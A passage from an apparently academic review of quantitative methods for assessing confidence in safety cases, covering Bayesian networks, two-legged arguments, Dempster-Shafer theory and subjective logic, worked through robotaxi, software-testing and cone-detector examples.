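Confidence in the claim about driving hazards is still 0.9 (0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.33), and confidence in the claim about vehicle faults, calculated the same way, is still 0.85.

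Leaving out an arrow between the two claims also assumes that, if the assessor knew whether the simulator was accurate, learning about one claim wouldn't change their confidence in the other. The assessor can therefore multiply within each row and add the results. The probability that both claims are true is 0.95 × 0.93 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.33 × 0.28, or about 0.782. The product rule gives 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, which is slightly too low.

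The probability that both claims are false is about 0.032, while multiplying the doubts gives 0.015. The shared simulator therefore slightly raises confidence in an argument that needs both claims, because the failures tend to coincide. If the two were alternative arguments for one claim, the same dependence would more than double the doubt about that claim.

Bayes' rule also lets the network update probabilities against the direction of the arrows. If road tests show that the driving-hazards claim is false, the probability that the simulator is inaccurate rises from 0.05 to about 0.34, and confidence in the vehicle-faults claim falls from 0.85 to about 0.68, even without new brake tests.

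### A network for software testing

Bloomfield and Rushby use a network to represent the argument that software is correct because it passed its tests. The specification says what the software should do. It has arrows to the software system and the test oracle (the method for judging whether each test passed), because both are based on it. The system and the oracle both have arrows to the test result. An error in the specification can therefore produce a wrong program and an oracle that accepts it.

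They then add a node for testability, meaning how likely tests derived from the specification are to reveal whether it captures what people wanted. The inputs are:

- The specification is correct with probability 99%.
- The system is correct with probability 99% if the specification is correct, and 50% if it isn't.
- A correct specification has high testability with probability 95%, and an incorrect one with probability 20%.
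- If the specification is correct, the oracle is correct with probability 99% when testability is high and 70% when it is low. If the specification is incorrect, these figures are 2% and 1%.
- A correct system always passes with a correct oracle, and passes half the time with a faulty one. An incorrect system passes 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% of the time with a faulty one.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that these numbers are "plucked from the air" and should not be considered realistic. They compare ordinary testing with testing that may begin only if the specification has high testability.

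| Probability | Any specification | High testability required |
|---|---|---|
| An incorrect system passes | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| A correct system passes | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| The system is correct, given a pass | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| The system is correct, given a failure | 59.21% | 36.33% |

The printed inputs don't reproduce all of these results. With those inputs, an incorrect system has a 13.7% chance of passing. The requirement lowers that to 7.6% and raises confidence after a pass from 99.79% to 99.91%. The published figures fit if an incorrect system tested with a faulty oracle passes about 86% of the time instead of 30%. The requirement helps with either value, but less with the printed inputs.

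Requiring high testability helps mainly by removing bad specifications. With these inputs, about a third of incorrect systems come from an incorrect specification, and for those the oracle is almost certain to be faulty as well. The requirement rejects 80% of incorrect specifications and only 5% of correct ones, so the share of incorrect systems that come from an incorrect specification falls to about a tenth. However, nearly 6% of all specifications fail the requirement, and about six in seven of those are correct.

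A tree that averages scores at each step can also show that the oracle is a weak point, but not that the oracle is most likely to fail in the projects where the program is wrong. It also doesn't give the probability that a system is correct after it fails a test. In this network, a system that fails ordinary testing is still more likely to be correct than not, which suggests that engineers should check the oracle as well as the program.

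### Two-legged arguments

The same problem arises when a developer offers two lines of argument, or legs, for one claim. The safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used a two-legged argument for the software of its main protection system. *Multi-Legged Arguments* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2003) began a formal theory of this practice. A 2004 version, *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, separates doubt about a leg's evidence from doubt about its assumptions.

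In one example, each leg's evidence gives 90% confidence in the claim if the leg's assumptions are true. The assumptions have a 10% chance of being false, and Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously treat the claim as false in that case. One leg alone then gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. With two legs, they also cautiously assume that two valid legs justify no more confidence than one. If r is the probability that both sets of assumptions are false, then:

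confidence in the claim ≥ 0.9 × (1 − r)

If the two sets of assumptions fail independently, r is 0.01 and confidence is at least 89.1%. If r is 0.05, that lower bound falls to 85.5%. If the assumptions always fail together, r is 0.1 and the second leg adds nothing to the original 81%.

Pairing tests with a mathematical proof can do better, since a valid proof makes the claim certain. With the same 10% doubt about each leg's assumptions, the proof alone gives 90% confidence in the claim. Adding the tests raises this to 98.1% if the two legs' assumptions are independent, but confidence stays at 90% if they always fail together.

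Bloomfield and Littlewood find it hard to believe that the branches are independent. If engineers learn that their tests didn't represent real operation, they have reason to think that they misunderstood the system more generally, and may have written the wrong specification for the proof too. Using separate teams offers limited protection. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of physicists' measurements of constants such as the speed of light, which found that the physicists were overconfident for more than a century, even though researchers around the world checked one another's work. Developers could choose assumptions that are unlikely to fail together, but weaker assumptions would probably require more evidence.

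Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a two-legged argument with a Bayesian network, part of which Bloomfield and Rushby later adapted. The claim is that a protection system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. One leg is a long run of failure-free tests, and the other is a formal verification, a proof that the program meets its specification. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that any program will pass verification against an incorrect specification and that a faulty test oracle never reports a failure.

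In a reasonably plausible example with 4,602 tests, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 and the two together leave 0.045, so the second leg is clearly worth having. But multiplying the doubts, which assumes the legs are independent, would have given about 0.014, less than a third of the network's figure.

### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also searched for beliefs under which favourable evidence would do harm, and found some. In this example, each leg raises confidence on its own, but adding the verification to the tests lowers it:

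| Evidence | No verification | Successful verification |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0.8001 | 0.9659 |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 0.9996 | 0.9671 |

The assessor in this example starts out almost certain that the specification is correct, but gives the program only about a 1% chance of being perfect. The assessor also believes that an imperfect program would almost never pass verification against a correct specification, while any program would pass against an incorrect one. These beliefs make a successful verification about 118 times as likely if the specification is wrong as if it is correct. When the verification succeeds after the tests, the assessor's probability that the specification is wrong rises from about 0.04% to 3.7%.

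If the specification is incorrect, the oracle is almost certainly faulty too, so the tests are worthless. Without tests, the verification does more good than harm, because it rules out nearly all the programs that are imperfect despite a correct specification. Once tests have removed most of the doubt about such programs, the verification adds little, and the new suspicion about the specification outweighs that benefit.

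The reversal in this example therefore needs several conditions together:

- Success must be much easier to explain by a faulty specification than by a good program.
- Errors in the specification and the oracle must tend to occur together.
- The first leg must already have removed most of the doubt that the second could remove.

Favourable evidence in a single leg can lower confidence for a similar reason. With another set of beliefs, 17,921 tests without a failure lower confidence from 0.996 to 0.668, because the assessor starts to suspect that the oracle is missing failures. Doubt about the oracle rises from 0.6% to 47%. Similarly, a robotaxi company whose incident log stayed empty for a year might wonder whether the log was recording incidents.

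Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the beliefs in the two-legged example look unrealistic, though they take no position on whether real experts would hold them. They also concede that their pessimistic assumptions may contribute to the effect. They found no case in which adding supportive tests to a supportive verification lowered confidence, and they prove that failure-free tests can't lower confidence in a claim that the system never fails. The reversal is a poor reason to avoid a second leg, but it is worth checking for, because an assessor can't assume that more supportive evidence always raises confidence, as it does when the doubts are multiplied together.

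Littlewood and Wright found these cases by deriving formulas for the whole network and searching over their inputs. They warn that an assessor who enters only one set of numbers into a software tool may never notice that slightly different beliefs would reverse the answer.

### Filling in the tables with NoisyAND and NoisyOR

A full conditional probability table soon becomes impractical. A claim with three true-or-false sub-claims needs 8 rows, and one with ten needs 1,024. Hobbs and Lloyd's NoisyAND and NoisyOR replace the table with a link weight for each sub-claim and one leakage value. If x is confidence in a sub-claim, v its link weight and k the leakage, the formulas are:

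NoisyAND = (1 − k) × [1 − v₁(1 − x₁)] × [1 − v₂(1 − x₂)] × …

NoisyOR = 1 − (1 − k) × (1 − v₁x₁) × (1 − v₂x₂) × …

In NoisyAND, leakage is the probability that the parent claim is false even if every sub-claim is true. In the earlier robotaxi example, where remote operations had a weight of 0.5, a leakage of 0.1 multiplies the result by 0.9, lowering it from 0.69 to about 0.62 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2)).

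Hobbs and colleagues use NoisyOR to combine two kinds of support for an algorithm, tests and a proof. They are 90% confident that engineers ran and recorded the tests properly, but give the tests a weight of only 0.17 because testing can't cover every case. The proof has weight 1, but nobody has checked it, so confidence in it is 50%. NoisyOR also allows for leakage, the probability that the parent claim is true even if every sub-claim is false. With no leakage, the combined confidence is 1 − (1 − 0.17 × 0.9) × (1 − 0.5), or about 0.58. Becoming certain of the test records would raise this only to just under 0.59, while raising confidence in the proof to 90% would raise it to 0.92, so the developer should pay for a review of the proof first.

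The user still has to choose the weights, the leakage and which of the two functions to use, which *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* counts as n + 2 decisions for a step with n sub-claims. Graydon and Holloway point out that Hobbs and Lloyd give no method for finding the weights or the leakage.

The formulas also assume that the sub-claims are independent. With weights of 1 and no leakage, NoisyAND gives 0.765 for the two branches that share a simulator, the same as the product rule. To get 0.782, the assessor has to add the simulator as a node and run the calculation over the whole network in the software.

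### Copying the tree or drawing a new network

Generating the network from the developer's existing argument would save work. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed a method for doing this, in which the network roughly mirrors the argument. Graydon and Holloway explain that the analyst grades each source of uncertainty from very low to very high confidence, and that each higher node is a weighted average of the nodes that feed it.

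Bloomfield and Rushby object that the tree shows which claims support which, but not the dependencies that make a network useful, such as two claims that could fail for the same reason. A network copied from their testing argument has arrows from the claims about the specification and the oracle to the claim that the software is correct. It has no arrow from the specification to the oracle, so it omits the dependence that is the main cause of misleading test results. They conclude that copying the tree into a network adds the complexity of Bayesian networks without their main benefit.

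The weighted average can also understate the effect of a problem with an essential component. Graydon and Holloway took Denney, Pai and Habli's example of an aircraft system that relies on a pitot tube to measure airspeed, and supposed that the tube had failed more often than the argument allowed. Confidence in safety fell only from high to medium, although the system can't work safely without the tube.

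A network drawn by hand can include the missing links, but the assessor has to think of them, and two assessors may draw different networks for the same argument. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend their ordinary formulas by default, and a hand-built network only for steps whose sub-claims depend on each other in complicated ways. They suggest that just drawing the network should reveal which steps those are.

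Hobbs and colleagues keep the tree and add details to each item of evidence, such as who produced it, who approved it and when, and what equipment they used. A program then looks for suspicious patterns and recalculates confidence, doubting every affected item at once. They tried it on an artificial but realistic 105-node safety case for a train control system. The program flagged a 29-page report that a reviewer had approved less than three hours after its submission. Doubting all of that reviewer's approvals lowered confidence in the top claim by about 68%, because she had approved almost all the verification reports.

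This method finds shared people and equipment that the diagram omits, but not shared assumptions that nobody has recorded. Entering the details by hand was tedious, although a company could take most of them from its document system. Hobbs and colleagues admit that a careless reviewer could evade the check by waiting a couple of days before approving an unread report.

Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, also build a network from an existing argument, in Goal Structuring Notation, but they first define what it means for a claim to be true in its context and for evidence to support it. They then check that the argument is well formed, and calculate only a lower limit on belief. A full calculation needs the probability that a conclusion is true when some of its premises are false, which experts can rarely estimate. Leaving those cases out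 gives:

P(conclusion) ≥ P(conclusion | all premises true) × P(all premises true)

Nešić and colleagues argue that this loses nothing of practical value, because a conclusion that could stand without one of its premises has more premises than it needs. That is too strict for two-legged arguments, where the developer adds a second leg in case the first fails. If the two legs are entered as premises with confidences of 95% and 90%, the lower limit can't exceed 90%, which is less than the 95% from the better leg alone. The limit is still valid, but it doesn't show what the second leg contributes.

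They tested the method on the modified safety cases that Graydon and Holloway had used to expose implausible results in earlier methods, and report that belief changed as expected each time. Nobody knows the correct belief for those cases, so the test shows that the method avoids known errors, but not that its figures are accurate. The probability that all premises are true still depends on how the premises are related. If the argument omits the fact that two of them rely on the same simulator, a network built from it will omit that link too.

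## How can a score tell missing evidence from contrary evidence?

An assessor might have 0.5 confidence that remote staff help in time because half of the 100 drills they watched went wrong. They might also choose 0.5 because they have seen no evidence favouring either answer. The company should fix the service in the first case and run some drills in the second, but the score is the same in both, and so is any score calculated from it further up the tree.

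Some methods therefore score ignorance separately. Most of them build on Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer extended in 1976, or on subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed later.

### Belief and plausibility

Ordinary probability divides a total of 1 among the possible answers. Dempster-Shafer theory also lets part of that total go to a set of answers without being divided among them. Each part is called a belief mass.

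Suppose a robotaxi's camera sees a distant traffic light. The evidence might justify a mass of 0.5 on "red", 0.3 on "red or yellow" and 0.2 on "red, yellow or green", the last of which amounts to not knowing the color. The belief in a statement is the total mass on sets that guarantee it. Its plausibility is the total mass on sets compatible with it, which equals one minus the belief in its negation. Red therefore has a belief of 0.5 and a plausibility of 1, and green has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.2.

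A claim in a safety case is either true or false, so there are three masses: one on "true", one on "false" and one on "true or false". The third mass is the gap between belief and plausibility and measures ignorance. With no drills, belief in timely help is 0 and plausibility is 1. After 100 drills with mixed results, they might be 0.49 and 0.51.

### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's example

Dempster's rule combines the masses from two sources. It multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other and gives each product to the answers that both sets allow. Some pairs of sets have no answer in common. The rule discards their products, which add up to the conflict K, and scales up the rest:

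m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs whose overlap is A] / (1 − K)

Suppose one source puts 0.6 on "true", the other puts 0.5, and both leave the rest uncommitted. The sources don't conflict. Multiplying their uncommitted masses gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the combined mass on "true" is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, showed that Dempster's rule can give an unreasonable result when sources disagree. In his example, two doctors examine a patient. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both allow, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The conflict, K, is the remaining 0.9999. Dividing 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999 gives 1, so the rule makes the tumour certain although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

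The first doctor gave concussion a plausibility of zero and the second gave meningitis a plausibility of zero, so if both are right, only the tumour is left. But a conflict of 0.9999 is a strong sign that at least one of them is wrong, and dividing by 1 − K removes that sign from the result.

Dempster's rule gives a very different answer if each doctor leaves a little weight uncommitted. Suppose each puts 0.98 on their own favoured diagnosis, 0.01 on the tumour and 0.01 on "any of the three". The rule then gives 0.49 each to meningitis and concussion, 0.015 to the tumour and 0.005 to "any of the three". An assessor who uses the rule should therefore give an answer zero plausibility only if they mean to rule it out, and should report K beside the result.

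Another remedy, from Ronald Yager, is to add the conflict to the mass on "don't know" instead of discarding it. In Zadeh's example, this leaves 0.0001 on the tumour and 0.9999 undecided. But it blurs the distinction between missing and contrary evidence, which the theory was meant to preserve. If one source puts 0.9 on a safety claim being true and another puts 0.9 on its being false, Yager's rule gives 0.09 to each and 0.82 to ignorance. A claim with strong evidence on both sides therefore looks like one with hardly any evidence.

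Dempster's rule also assumes that the sources rest on distinct evidence. If two reports describe the same night test and each puts 0.8 on "true", the rule gives 0.96. *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2007) proposes a "cautious" rule for reliable sources whose evidence may overlap. Under this rule, combining a belief with itself changes nothing, so the two reports still give 0.8.

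### Opinions in subjective logic

An opinion in subjective logic has four numbers. Belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u add up to 1, like the three masses above. The base rate a is the probability that the assessor would give the claim without any evidence, often 0.5. To get a single probability from an opinion, the assessor adds the base rate's share of the uncertainty:

projected probability = b + a × u

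With r favourable and s contrary observations, the usual conversion is:

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 is a conventional weight that makes uncertainty start at 1 and shrink as observations accumulate. The drills that went well half the time give (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), and no drills give (0, 0, 1). With a base rate of 0.5, both opinions have a projected probability of 0.5, but the uncertainty is 0.02 in the first and 1 in the second.

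Each opinion also corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. The curve is flat when there is no evidence and has a narrow peak when there is a lot.

Jøsang's operators combine opinions. When a parent claim needs two independent sub-claims and both base rates are 0.5, the conjunction is:

b = b₁b₂ + (b₁u₂ + u₁b₂) / 3

d = d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂

u = u₁u₂ + 2(b₁u₂ + u₁b₂) / 3

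The parent's base rate is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The formula multiplies each branch's belief by the other branch's uncertainty, then assigns one third of each product to the parent's belief and two thirds to its uncertainty. This split makes the parent's projected probability exactly equal to the product of the two branches' projected probabilities. Other base rates need different fractions.

Alternative support, where either of two independent sub-claims would be enough, is the mirror image:

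b = b₁ + b₂ − b₁b₂

d = d₁d₂ + (d₁u₂ + u₁d₂) / 3

u = u₁u₂ + 2(d₁u₂ + u₁d₂) / 3

Here the parent's base rate is 0.75. Cumulative fusion is for two independent sources of evidence about one claim. With D = u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂, it gives:

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / D

d = (d₁u₂ + d₂u₁) / D

u = u₁u₂ / D

Fusion does the same as adding up the observations behind the two opinions, and the base rate stays as it was.

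### A thin branch and a contradicted one

Suppose an assessor looks at the robotaxi case at an early stage. The company has run two remote operations drills, both successful, and the assessor's opinion on remote operations is (0.5, 0, 0.5). The company also has many tests and maintenance records on vehicle faults. Most are favourable, but some suggest that sensors fail in ways the tests missed, so the opinion on vehicle faults is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Both opinions have a projected probability of 0.75.

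The top claim needs both branches. The conjunction gives:

b = 0.5 × 0.7 + (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) / 3 = 0.48

d = 0 + 0.2 − 0 × 0.2 = 0.20

u = 0.5 × 0.1 + 2(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) / 3 = 0.32

The projected probability is 0.48 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.56, the same as the ordinary product rule gives. The table compares this case with two others in which both branches also have a projected probability of 0.75.

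| Remote operations | Vehicle faults | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin evidence | Contradicted | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Thin evidence | Thin evidence | 0.42 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Contradicted | Contradicted | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

In the second row, the company mainly needs more tests. In the third, it needs to change the cars, because more tests would probably confirm what it already knows. Belief alone would be a poor guide, since it is highest in the row with the most contrary evidence.

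Choosing the wrong operator matters as much here as it does with plain probabilities. If either branch were enough alone, the same two opinions would give (0.85, 0.03, 0.12) and a projected probability of 0.94. If both opinions were about a single claim, fusing them would give (0.73, 0.18, 0.09) and a projected probability of 0.77.

A claim with no evidence has a projected probability of 0.5 only because somebody chose 0.5 as the base rate, which may be far too high for the claim that a new hazard list is complete. An assessor who reports only the projected probability also loses the distinction between missing and contrary evidence, which is the reason for using opinions.

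### Turning a list of doubts into an opinion

Many safety arguments have few repeated trials to count, but they may have a list of defeaters. Duan, Rayadurgam and colleagues (2016), in *Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases Using the Beta Distribution*, start from the defeater counts of Goodenough and colleagues. They use the number of eliminated defeaters as one parameter of a beta distribution, α, and the number still open as the other, β. Eliminated defeaters move the peak of the curve towards 1, and open ones move it towards 0. More defeaters of either kind make the curve narrower.

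Duan and colleagues give the example of an X-ray scanner that must not deliver an excessive dose. The developer has eliminated 11 of 13 defeaters for the software and 5 of 17 for a hardware timer. Adding these gives 16 of 30, and the beta distribution with α = 16 and β = 14 peaks near 0.5. But an excessive dose can occur only if both the software and the timer fail, so they argue that the counts should not be added. Instead, they use the better branch alone, 11 of 13, as a cautious figure for the two safeguards together.

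The research institute fortiss built this approach into AutoFOCUS, its model-based design tool. Users enter the counts for the leaf claims and a weight for each claim, and the tool calculates the rest. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess, 2018) gives a similar example in which 25 of 60 becomes an opinion with a belief of 0.4, a disbelief of 0.56 and an uncertainty of 0.03. Those figures fit the conversion above with r = 25 and s = 35. By the same conversion, the 15 of 29 in the AutoFOCUS example becomes a belief of about 0.48, a disbelief of about 0.45 and an uncertainty of about 0.06.

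A disbelief of 0.45 is high for a system that nobody has shown to be unsafe. It comes from counting each open defeater as an observation against the claim. Goodenough and colleagues define an open defeater as only a doubt that nobody has removed yet, which is missing evidence. If the assessor thinks of ten more doubts and investigates none of them, the share of doubts removed drops from 15 of 29 to 15 of 39, and the opinion becomes (0.37, 0.59, 0.05). Disbelief rises and uncertainty falls, although nobody has learned anything about the system.

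An assessor could avoid this by separating the open defeaters that have been confirmed from those nobody has investigated. Suppose 2 of the 14 open defeaters have been confirmed and the other 12 have not been investigated. If the 2 count as disbelief and the 12 as uncertainty, the opinion is about (0.48, 0.06, 0.45). Nigam and colleagues do something like this for security. In their example, a safety argument starts at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If nobody has assessed its security, uncertainty rises to 0.7. A favourable assessment raises belief to 0.9, and an unfavourable one raises disbelief to about 0.7. The size of these changes depends on a weight that the user chooses.

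The conversion also treats doubts as repeated trials of the same thing, like drills. Duan and colleagues let each doubt be weighted from 0.5 to 2 according to its importance, but a weight of 2 has the same effect as a second observation. Doubling every weight in the AutoFOCUS example would halve the uncertainty without any new evidence. Their version also gives full confidence whenever no defeater is left open, no matter how few defeaters were listed.

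### Matching the rule to the argument step

Bloomfield and Rushby compare their own classification of argument steps with those of several methods that use belief theories. Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues distinguish two basic kinds of step, to which they reduce steps whose sub-claims overlap or contain one another. Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski distinguish four kinds.

| How the sub-claims support the parent | Ayoub and colleagues | Cyra and Górski |
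|---|---|---|
| Each supports the whole parent claim | Standard Dempster-Shafer combination | Yager's rule |
| Each covers a separate part | Weighted average of the masses | Similar to a weighted average, with room for a part that no sub-claim covers |
| Every one is necessary | No separate kind | A rule of their own |
| Together they are enough, but not all are necessary | No separate kind | A rule of their own |

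The weighted average keeps contrary evidence visible. If one part is well supported and another of equal weight is contradicted, the parent receives similar amounts of belief and disbelief. But many good parts can outweigh a bad one, and Graydon and Holloway used this weakness to build counterexamples to Ayoub's method. Cyra and Górski's last two kinds differ in what a failed sub-claim means. If every sub-claim is necessary, the failure of one refutes the parent. Otherwise, it may only leave the parent unsupported.

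In Cyra and Górski's scheme, assessors choose a decision, roughly how far to accept or reject the claim, and a degree of confidence in that decision, rather than assigning masses directly. These combine into a 24-point scale, which the method converts to belief and plausibility. Assessors can therefore distinguish a confident rejection from a hesitant one.

Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, simplify the theory by fixing disbelief at zero, so that whatever isn't belief is uncertainty. For alternative arguments, they use NoisyOR without leakage. With link weights p = 0.9 from sub-claim B and q = 0.7 from sub-claim C, and beliefs g(B) = 0.8 and g(C) = 0.7, belief in the parent claim A is 0.857. To see which input matters most, they set each one to 0 and then to 1. Changing g(B) has the largest effect, moving belief in A from 0.49 to 0.949.

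For complementary arguments, where the parent needs both sub-claims, B and C, p and q are weights. Full belief in both gives the parent belief v = (p + q)/2. Full belief in B alone gives v(1 − q), and full belief in C alone gives v(1 − p). With the same four inputs, the result is about 0.52.

Setting v to the average weight means that, oddly, the less important an added sub-claim is, the more it lowers belief in the parent. Suppose B has a weight of 1 and the developer adds a minor sub-claim C with a weight of 0.1. Even with full belief in both, belief in the parent can't exceed 0.55, while B alone would have given 1.

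Guiochet and colleagues applied the method to a rehabilitation robot, using a network of 65 nodes in which all but two of the arguments were complementary. The software calculated the results in a few minutes. Because the method always sets disbelief to zero, it can't distinguish a failed test of the robot from a test that nobody ran. They justify the zero by saying that a safety case contains only evidence that supports it, which is true at most of a finished case.

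Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2024), in *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, derive the rule for each step from logic instead of choosing a formula because it behaves suitably. They write the relation between premises and conclusion as logical expressions, assign belief masses to those expressions, and work out what follows for the conclusion. They distinguish four kinds of argument, which are simple, conjunctive, disjunctive and hybrid.

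For example, a step might contain the rule "if the signal delay is short, help arrives in time" with a mass of 0.9, and the reverse rule "if the delay is not short, help does not arrive in time" with a mass of 0.2. If the assessor's belief that the delay is short is 0.7 and their disbelief is 0.2, then their belief that help arrives in time is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, their disbelief is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the remaining 0.33 is uncertainty. Disbelief in a sub-claim therefore adds to disbelief in its parent only in proportion to the mass on the reverse rule.

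Experts must answer more questions with this method, because every rule needs its own mass. Idmessaoud and colleagues provide a procedure for collecting these judgements, and a version that uses an ordered scale instead of numbers.

### Two opinions for every link

Herd and colleagues do much the same in subjective logic. They assign an opinion to every claim, assumption and item of evidence, and two opinions to every link, one about the conclusion if the premise is true and one about the conclusion if it is false. These two opinions replace a written justification for the link. The conditional deduction operator combines them with the opinion on the premise to derive an opinion on the conclusion.

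When several sub-claims support one parent claim, the developer chooses the operator based on the role the sub-claims are meant to play: conjunction if all of them are necessary, alternative support if they are alternative routes to the parent, and fusion if they redundantly support the same claim.

In the example, the top claim needs both of its branches. One branch has two redundant lines of support, but only the first has any evidence. The other branch has two alternative safety measures. Each positive link opinion is (0.95, 0, 0.05).

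| Opinions on the three items of evidence | Resulting opinion on the top claim |
|---|---|
| All (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| All (1, 0, 0) | (0.86, 0, 0.14) |
| (0.9, 0, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) |

Even with perfect evidence, an uncertainty of 0.14 remains. All of it comes from the links, so better tests could not remove it. The line of support without evidence does not lower the score, because fusing an opinion with complete ignorance leaves the opinion unchanged. An average would have lowered it. In the last row, a disbelief of 0.3 in one safety measure almost disappears, because the other measure is enough on its own if it works.

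The opinions for false premises are harder to accept. Herd and colleagues set all of them to complete disbelief, (0, 1, 0), to be conservative. This is reasonable for a sub-claim that the parent claim requires, but not for evidence that turns out to be worthless, because a bad report on signal delays would then be treated as showing that the delays are too long. Setting the opinion for a false premise to (0, 0, 1) would replace that disbelief with uncertainty.

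An assessor can leave the top claim conditional on an assumption, as in "safe, provided the cars stay out of the tunnel", or combine it with an opinion on whether the cars will stay out. The method then marks the assumption as used, so that nobody discounts for it again higher up in the argument. Lower confidence in the assumption makes the opinion on the top claim both less favourable and less precise. In one of the three trials of this, the opinion on the assumption is (0, 1, 0), which means full disbelief, but it is labelled "full uncertainty", a small slip that shows how easily even specialists confuse disbelief with uncertainty.

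The example is artificial, and the operators for conjunction, alternative support and cumulative fusion all assume independent evidence. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption often fails, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset. The number of link opinions also grows with the size of the argument.

### Updating confidence while the cars drive

A robotaxi company keeps collecting evidence after its cars are on the road. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) uses safety performance indicators to update opinions. In UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, each indicator belongs to a claim in the safety case and has a threshold. Crossing the threshold is a violation and counts against the claim.

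The test system detects traffic cones at roadworks. In design tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives an opinion of about 0.956 belief, 0.043 disbelief and 0.001 uncertainty on the claim about its performance. Some uncertainty is then added because the test data may not represent the road.

In operation, a monitor takes ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance, and as a success otherwise. Ten successes give an opinion on the indicator of (0.83, 0, 0.17), and nine successes with one violation give (0.75, 0.08, 0.17). The update has two steps:

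- Fuse the opinion on the claim with the opinion on the indicator, so that confidence grows slowly while all goes well.
- Move some of the claim's belief to disbelief, in proportion to the belief that the indicator was violated. Uncertainty stays the same.

The second step is a deliberate departure from Bayes' rule. With fusion alone, one bad frame in ten would hardly change an opinion based on 2,440 cones. If the second step moves a twelfth of the belief (the 0.08 above), belief in the original claim falls from 0.956 to about 0.876, and it would then take around 440 windows without a violation to recover. The resulting figure is useful as an alarm, but it is no longer the probability you would get by starting from the test data and weighing all the observations equally.

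Herd, Heinemann and colleagues ran the detector in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scene the detector missed several cones, probably because some hid others. Belief in the claim dropped at once and recovered slowly. By the end, the opinion was less favourable but more certain than at the start. A drive without violations raised belief and lowered uncertainty. A short drive at night left some uncertainty because there were too few observations. The method should produce all three outcomes, but a few simulated scenes show only that it works as designed.

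Some details would need to change before a fleet could use it:

- If no cones are within range, the monitor counts the frame as a success. A car on an empty road would therefore build up confidence in a cone detector that had nothing to detect, which turns missing evidence into favourable evidence.
- The simulator knows where every cone is. A real car doesn't know which cones it has missed, so the company would need another way to find out.
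- The size of the penalty depends on the window. One violation moves about a twelfth of the belief with ten frames, but only about a hundredth with 100.
- The method assumes that windows are independent, while successive windows may show almost the same scene.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues also intend any violation to lower confidence in the claim, but a violation can't lower it when the claim starts with little evidence and most frames in the window are good. If the opinion starts at (0, 0, 1), nine successes and one violation raise belief to about 0.69, even after the penalty.

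A deeper problem is that the starting opinion's belief of 0.956 is the share of cones the detector found, not the confidence that the detector is good enough. Given 2,440 independent and representative trials, the detector almost certainly meets a requirement to find at least 90% of cones and almost certainly fails a requirement to find at least 99%. The conversion gives a belief of 0.956 in both cases because it doesn't take the requirement into account. To get confidence in the claim, an assessor would have to calculate how much of the beta distribution lies above the required detection rate.

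### Soundness and strength

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that belief theories can be a plausible way to evaluate evidence, but they object to carrying belief and disbelief up through the argument. In their view, these methods use one calculation to decide whether the argument is logically sound, weigh the objections to it, and measure how strong it is. Their own method requires an answer to every serious defeater before anyone calculates confidence, so there is no contrary evidence left to score. They add that the many competing versions of Dempster's rule suggest that its users haven't settled how to apply it.

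Combining evidence into a score can hide a counterexample. Suppose 20 attempts to take control of a robotaxi fail and one succeeds. Converting these counts into a score gives 0.87 for belief, 0.04 for disbelief and 0.09 for uncertainty, so the claim looks well supported. But if the claim is that nobody can take control of the cars, the one success refutes it, however many attempts failed. Someone has to check for such counterexamples before calculating the score.

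The best reply concerns evidence that counts against a claim without refuting it. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues point out that a defeater in a purely logical assessment either refutes a claim or has no effect on it, so it can't show counter-evidence building up. One frame with missed cones doesn't refute a claim about how often the detector works, but a hundred might. Such evidence keeps arriving after a regulator has approved the case, and it would be impractical to stop the whole fleet and repeat the logical review after every bad frame. The company can use the growth in disbelief to decide when a new review is due.

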